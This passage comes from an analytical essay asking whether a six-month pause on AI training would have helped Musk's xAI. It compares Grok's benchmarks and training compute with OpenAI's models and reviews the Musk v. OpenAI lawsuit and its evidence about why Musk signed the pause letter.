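No lab paused, so we can see how far xAI got at its own speed. It released Grok to a limited number of US users at the start of November 2023, about seven months after the letter and five weeks after a six-month pause would have ended. xAI wrote that it had trained Grok-0, an early model with 33 billion parameters, after announcing the company in July. It said it had developed Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot, over the four months before the release. It called Grok "the best we could do with 2 months of training".

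xAI published its own comparison with other models. GPT-3.5 was the model that ChatGPT had used at its launch a year earlier.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8k) | 57.1% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| Writing short Python programs (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 63.2% | 67% |
| Harder school mathematics (MATH) | 23.5% | 23.9% | 42.5% |
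| Hungarian national school-leaving exam in mathematics | 41% | 59% | 68% |

Grok-1 came close to GPT-4 only at programming. On the harder mathematics problems it was level with GPT-3.5. The Hungarian exam is perhaps the most informative result, because it appeared after xAI had collected its training data, so Grok could not have memorised the answers, as models sometimes do with well-known tests. But xAI's own staff marked the exam. Outsiders could test the model properly only after 17 March 2024, when xAI published its 314 billion parameters. It was the largest language model released publicly up to then, according to *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024).

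xAI attributed the gap to GPT-4's much larger amounts of training data and computation. That is believable, although another passage in its announcement seems to point the other way, where it describes keeping "tens of thousands of GPUs" in step "for months on end". Twenty thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of peak would have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the estimate for GPT-4. Either Grok-1 had fewer or older chips than this, or the passage describes work at that scale in general.

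Pixel Envy's blog post *Grok* sets out the case that Grok didn't break the terms of the letter Musk had signed, since FLI had asked for a six-month pause, seven months had passed, and Grok was weaker than GPT-4 anyway. The post treats this defence as pedantic and argues that nobody who shared FLI's worry about a dangerous race would launch a chatbot that advertises its "spicy" and "rebellious" answers.

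The point about dates is weaker than it looks. FLI wanted labs to pause training, regardless of when they released anything, and xAI began developing Grok-1 in July, when a six-month pause would have had almost three months left. Grok complied with the letter because it was less powerful than GPT-4, the letter's limit. The author's complaint about the spirit of the letter is fair, but it concerns Musk's consistency. A chatbot only somewhat better than GPT-3.5 doesn't show that he would have profited from a pause.

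Musk was far behind OpenAI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it in March 2023, so the model must have been ready by mid-September 2022. xAI still couldn't match it more than thirteen months later, in November 2023.

### Colossus and after

xAI reached GPT-4's scale with Grok-2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That was in August 2024, seventeen months after Musk incorporated the company and nearly two years after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

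xAI then passed every other developer, at least in training computation. It trained Grok-3 on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, which had 100,000 H100s by then. At 40% of peak performance, a cluster that size could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk said Grok-3 took ten times as much computation as Grok-2, while Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies about fifteen times. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

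Grok 4 followed that summer, and Epoch AI called its training run the largest known at the time, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that it had to rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Even if the 10,000 GPUs of 2023 had all been H100s, they would have needed almost three years to complete the run.

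Money and building speed were enough for xAI to overtake OpenAI's known training runs within two years of its founding, without a pause. This gives critics some support, because a company that could build Colossus in four months might have used six months well. But when it built Colossus, xAI had investors, staff and a working training system, which it lacked in March 2023.

xAI's lead in computing power didn't last, and it never produced a lasting lead in model quality. By Epoch AI's median estimates, xAI was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100s in December 2025, against 1,743,000 at OpenAI and 1,190,000 at Anthropic, which probably made it fifth of the five big American labs. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. On 6 May Musk announced that xAI would stop operating independently, and he leased Anthropic the original Colossus, which had grown to 220,000 GPUs. By then all his co-founders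 had left, Liang writes, and Musk had admitted that xAI was "not built right the first time around".

Liang's conclusion that Musk had given up competing for the best model was premature, since the renamed SpaceXAI has kept releasing versions of Grok. But when a user on X asked Musk on 10 November 2026 how his unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good". He said Grok 5 should pass it within "2 or 3 months". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) points out that he offered no test results and that Anthropic had released two newer models the day before his reply. SpaceX's AI business surprised Wall Street that autumn with a quarterly profit, which, according to Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق*, came from renting out computing power in Memphis.

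### The likely gain and the gain Musk may have expected

xAI would probably have gained very little on OpenAI from a pause, perhaps nothing, because OpenAI wasn't about to train a larger model. It might have gained a few months on Google. xAI could not have used the time to win over OpenAI's customers, because ChatGPT would have stayed on the market and xAI had no product to sell until after the six months would have ended. Musk might have hurried more if his rivals had paused, but he would still have needed to find researchers and get a cluster running.

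A longer pause would have helped xAI more. If the labs had stopped for eighteen months, xAI could have reached GPT-4's level of computation just as they were starting again. Anyone who expected the pause to last well beyond six months had reason to think it would help newcomers, although by then the audits FLI proposed and new regulators might have slowed xAI too.

Musk's motive depends on what he expected when he signed in March 2023, before Altman had said anything about GPT-5. Altman's complaint implies that FLI had believed OpenAI was training GPT-5. According to The Decoder, Morgan Stanley had claimed the same in February, based on Nvidia's sales figures. If Musk believed this too, he would have expected a pause to interrupt the training of OpenAI's next model.

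Musk may also have overestimated how fast xAI could move. His forecast for Grok 5 is optimistic, and with similar optimism in 2023 he could have relied on the H100 estimate above, ignored everything it leaves out, and expected to match GPT-4 by early summer. A six-month pause would then have seemed very valuable to him. That a pause would actually have helped xAI only slightly therefore does little to clear him, since he could have been acting on the gain he expected.

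But Musk would also have needed to believe that the labs might stop, and he has since called the pause futile. Marcus, another signatory, also told the senators in May that he didn't consider a pause realistic and had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. Tesla had been building its own AI systems for years, so Musk had more experience than most signatories with how long a computing project takes. If he drew on that experience, he would have known that a company with no team could do very little by September.

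## What the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI showed

In 2023, critics had to infer Musk's motives from press reports and a company registration. Musk later sued OpenAI, which allowed the company to set out the charge in court papers and question him under oath.

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit purpose for which he and the two men had founded OpenAI. He withdrew the suit in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. xAI later joined him as a plaintiff. On 9 April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims against both Musk and xAI, meaning claims of its own within the same lawsuit.

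### How OpenAI put the charge

In its counterclaims, OpenAI alleged that Musk "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 without announcing that he meant to compete, and days later "noisily supported" a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4. OpenAI said the effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". Parr and Hoffman had made a similar charge two years earlier, but OpenAI was a rival and wanted a court to hold Musk liable.

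OpenAI's passage on the letter alleged what the moratorium would have done, but didn't allege that Musk signed the letter for that purpose. Just before it, OpenAI accused him of a campaign "designed to take down OpenAI and clear the field for himself", and readers will naturally take the letter as part of that campaign. But OpenAI's introduction left the letter out of its list of his methods, which included press attacks, social media posts, a demand for company records, lawsuits and a sham takeover bid. OpenAI made all its allegations about other people's conduct "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a party believes but can't vouch for first-hand. It cited no document or witness for the passage on the letter.

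Some of OpenAI's details are slanted. It used "days" to describe a gap of thirteen days by FLI's date for the letter, or almost three weeks by the letter's public release. It also attributed the warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" to Musk, though FLI's staff wrote those words. The claim about stalling is harder to defend, because Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. OpenAI could reply that plans change, or that it wanted to keep the option, but it didn't address the point in that passage.

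OpenAI also alleged that, a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential and commercially sensitive documents from the company. According to OpenAI, Musk presented the demand as a former donor and director's concern about Microsoft's influence, and never mentioned that he was building a competitor. When OpenAI asked for the usual restrictions on how he could use the documents, the lawyer said it would "regret this conversation". Musk got access and, two weeks later, criticized OpenAI on television.

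If this account is accurate, it is better evidence of commercial motives than the letter, because confidential documents would help a competitor more than signing the letter would. But the account comes only from OpenAI, and someone preparing to sue over Microsoft's role would have wanted the same documents. The secrecy is also doubtful, because the press had reported on X.AI Corp. more than two weeks before Musk would have got access. The television interview was in mid-May, which puts his access around the start of that month.

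Musk tried to have the counterclaims dismissed. Sophia (2025), in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August 2025, finding the allegations legally sufficient. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are true.

Musk and xAI filed their formal answer a year later, on 10 August 2026, and denied OpenAI's main allegations, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk responded to 127 specific allegations, including by denying that he was "incensed" when he left OpenAI's board in 2018. He also pleaded "unclean hands", a defence that the other side has behaved too badly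 in the matter to deserve the court's help. OpenAI still has to prove its case, and the denials don't require Musk to explain why he signed the pause letter.

### What Musk said under oath

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 without the counterclaims. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* explains that the judge had postponed them to a second phase because they concerned later events than Musk's claims did. The pause letter therefore mattered mainly as evidence of whether Musk meant what he said about AI.

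In cross-examination, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether xAI had made its own advanced models open source, according to Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Musk said, "No, but it will." Savitt then turned to the letter and asked why Musk had not disclosed xAI. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, according to the copy of the coverage on techyes. The exchange probably took place on 30 April, because The Mendocino Voice's report on that day includes the questions about open source, and Fortune (2026) reports that the judge excused Musk from the stand the same day.

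According to the live coverage, Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, but he incorporated xAI first. The error is probably the reporter's rather than Savitt's, because OpenAI gave the correct order in its counterclaims and Savitt's question makes most sense if Musk already had a company to disclose.

In the reported exchange, Musk did not claim to have told anyone about the company or say why he had kept quiet. Because the letter had no legal force, it could work only by persuading people, so its readers had more reason to care about a signatory's interests. The number of other signatories doesn't justify his silence, since hardly any of them were founding an AI laboratory.

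The answer is consistent with Musk's statements outside court that he expected nothing to come of the letter, but it doesn't make quite the same claim. A non-binding letter can still have consequences. FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause, and a moratorium would have bound everyone.

Savitt asked about the middle version of the charge, that Musk had hidden a business interest. In the reported exchange, he didn't ask why Musk had signed, which is the more important question. This may have been good tactics, because asking would have invited Musk to tell the jury how dangerous he thinks AI is. The judge had made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that she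 barred Stuart Russell, who had advised FLI on the pause letter, from telling the jury that AI might wipe out humanity.

Savitt came closer to making the strong version of the charge in the rest of his questioning. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AI as OpenAI's team was, without disputing Musk's fears about it. He implied that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. That would fit the timing of the letter, but not Musk's warnings in 2017, when he sat on OpenAI's board.

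Musk played down the rivalry at the trial. Asked whether Grok lagged far behind ChatGPT, he acknowledged that xAI had a "very small market share" and called it only "technically" a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. In July 2023 he had said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Both statements can be true, since a company can compete and do badly. But he had a reason to make xAI sound harmless in court, and its market share in 2026 is weak evidence of what he hoped for in March 2023.

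OpenAI's lawyers also stressed that xAI is a business. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Sarah Eddy asked jurors in her closing argument whether, if Musk really believed AGI had to be built by an open-source non-profit, he would not have launched his own company as one. This is a strong point against his lawsuit, which attacked OpenAI for seeking profit, but weaker evidence about why he backed the pause. Musk could have feared AI and still thought that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to compete, as OpenAI's other founders had concluded by 2019.

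Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical too. Before the jury came in, she told the lawyers that Musk was himself building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She was commenting on an irony, not making a finding. Her remark amounts to the charge of inconsistency, but a person who wanted a pause only if everybody paused could agree with her description and see no contradiction.

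(She also told Musk's lawyer Steven Molo that "this entire trial is a giant irony", but that was on another day, in an argument over whether he had misstated something.)

### Documents and witnesses from before the letter

To settle why Musk signed, a court would need evidence of what he was thinking in March 2023, such as a message in which he said what he hoped the letter would do. Most of the evidence about his plans for an AI company comes from other years.

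One exhibit was an email from Musk to Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve. Robertson reports that Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google DeepMind and had decided to try to build one through Tesla. The email seems to date from around his departure from OpenAI, when he also proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. If so, he wanted his own AI laboratory years before ChatGPT, and critics oversimplify when they say he took an interest only after OpenAI had succeeded. But the email doesn't make him look disinterested, because he wanted to build the counterweight through a company he ran.

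OpenAI's counterclaims describe an earlier filing similar to the one in Nevada. On 15 September 2017, during the founders' negotiations over a for-profit company, Musk had Jared Birchall, the head of his family office, register a Delaware corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The other founders refused Musk's terms, and the plan failed. X.AI Corp., of which Birchall became secretary, was therefore at least the second AI company that Musk had registered before it had a working business.

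If Musk tends to register companies early to keep his options open, the 9 March filing is slightly weaker evidence that he had firmly decided to compete. His recruiting that February still suggests that he had.

Altman testified that Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, resigned from OpenAI's board, that Musk announced xAI shortly afterwards, and that "a lot of efforts to recruit our employees" followed, according to Lopatto (2026). The announcement came in July, well after the letter, so this testimony doesn't establish an earlier start for xAI. New companies normally recruit from competitors, whether or not their owners would prefer a pause. Birchall, whom Musk's lawyers planned to call after Musk, was better placed to know when the plans for xAI began, because he had handled its incorporation.

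Other testimony casts some doubt on the view that Musk has always wanted developers to slow down. Local News Matters recalls testimony that he called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the man warned him that a race for AGI could be unsafe. The meeting probably dates from Musk's time at OpenAI. If so, it came at least five years before he signed a letter that made much the same complaint about racing. He may have changed his mind, or just lost his temper.

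The figure for Musk's donations to OpenAI also changed, from the roughly $100 million he claimed on Twitter in March 2023 to the $38 million at issue in the trial. The larger figure may have included other kinds of help. If it didn't, he overstated his donations by about $62 million, which is a reason not to rely on his word alone about the letter.

None of this evidence records why Musk signed the letter. OpenAI didn't quote a document giving his reason when it made the allegation, and Savitt didn't show Musk one in the reported exchange. OpenAI's lawyers had emails, text messages and diary entries among hundreds of exhibits, and a message about stalling OpenAI would have been the obvious thing to produce when they raised the letter. No such message seems to have surfaced, which counts slightly in Musk's favour, but the trial was mainly about earlier events, OpenAI might be saving material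 for the second phase, and people don't always write down their motives.

The same reasoning applies to Musk. If he had told a colleague in March 2023 that he expected the labs to ignore the letter but wanted to be on record, the message would have helped him when Savitt questioned his good faith. No such message seems to have surfaced either. The lawsuit didn't change the order of events, with the company first and the letter second, but it added a sworn answer in which Musk didn't explain his silence.

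### A verdict about a deadline

The jury heard eleven days of testimony from more than twenty witnesses. On 18 May it took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims unanimously, finding that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted the verdict at once. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (The Ringer, 2026).

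The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Under the verdict form, according to Mondaq, they were to skip that question if they found that the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment had come too late. The remaining claim, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach the trust, failed along with the breach claim.

The jury's decision had even less to do with Musk's motives in 2023. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, and The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the resulting cut-off dates, the latest of which is August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out and seven months before the pause letter. The jurors could find that Musk's claims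 dated from before the cut-off dates without considering why he signed the letter.

The lawsuit bears indirectly on the charge through the dispute over when Musk understood how much OpenAI had changed. Musk argued that he understood the full extent only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. If he did know earlier, and complained in earnest only once he had a competing company, his later attacks look more commercially motivated. But the verdict doesn't establish what he knew, because a claim can expire when a person ought to have discovered the problem, even if he didn't. A person can also be slow to sue for many reasons.

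Savitt told reporters that the verdict confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but nobody had asked the jury to decide that. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality" (quoted in Metz and Rocha, *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*). He was right that they hadn't decided the merits, but that also means they didn't clear him of the motives that OpenAI alleged.

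### The appeal and the counterclaims

Musk promised to appeal straight away, but the case still had unresolved claims, and a party usually has to wait for a final judgment on all claims before appealing. On 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims from the first phase, which would let him appeal without waiting for the rest. Mondaq, whose account runs to August 2026, reports that by then she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

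In July, xAI gave notice of an appeal in a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring its staff. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* explains the difference between the two cases. A different judge had dismissed the trade secrets case twice. The appeal has led to some misleading headlines, but it has nothing to do with the May verdict or the pause letter.

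OpenAI's counterclaims belong to the second phase and were still pending in August, when Musk and xAI answered them. They rest on California law against unfair competition and interference with another company's expected business. OpenAI could use the letter to support its account of a long campaign by Musk against it, and its lawyers could question him about the letter again. But the letter would probably serve only as background, because signing a public letter is lawful and lawyers have much more to argue about in the takeover bid and the lawsuits. A judgment for either side might therefore not settle why Musk signed.

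The case may also end without a judgment. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor to mediate the whole dispute, including the counterclaims. The talks are confidential, and Proctor must tell the court only whether they took place and whether they succeeded.
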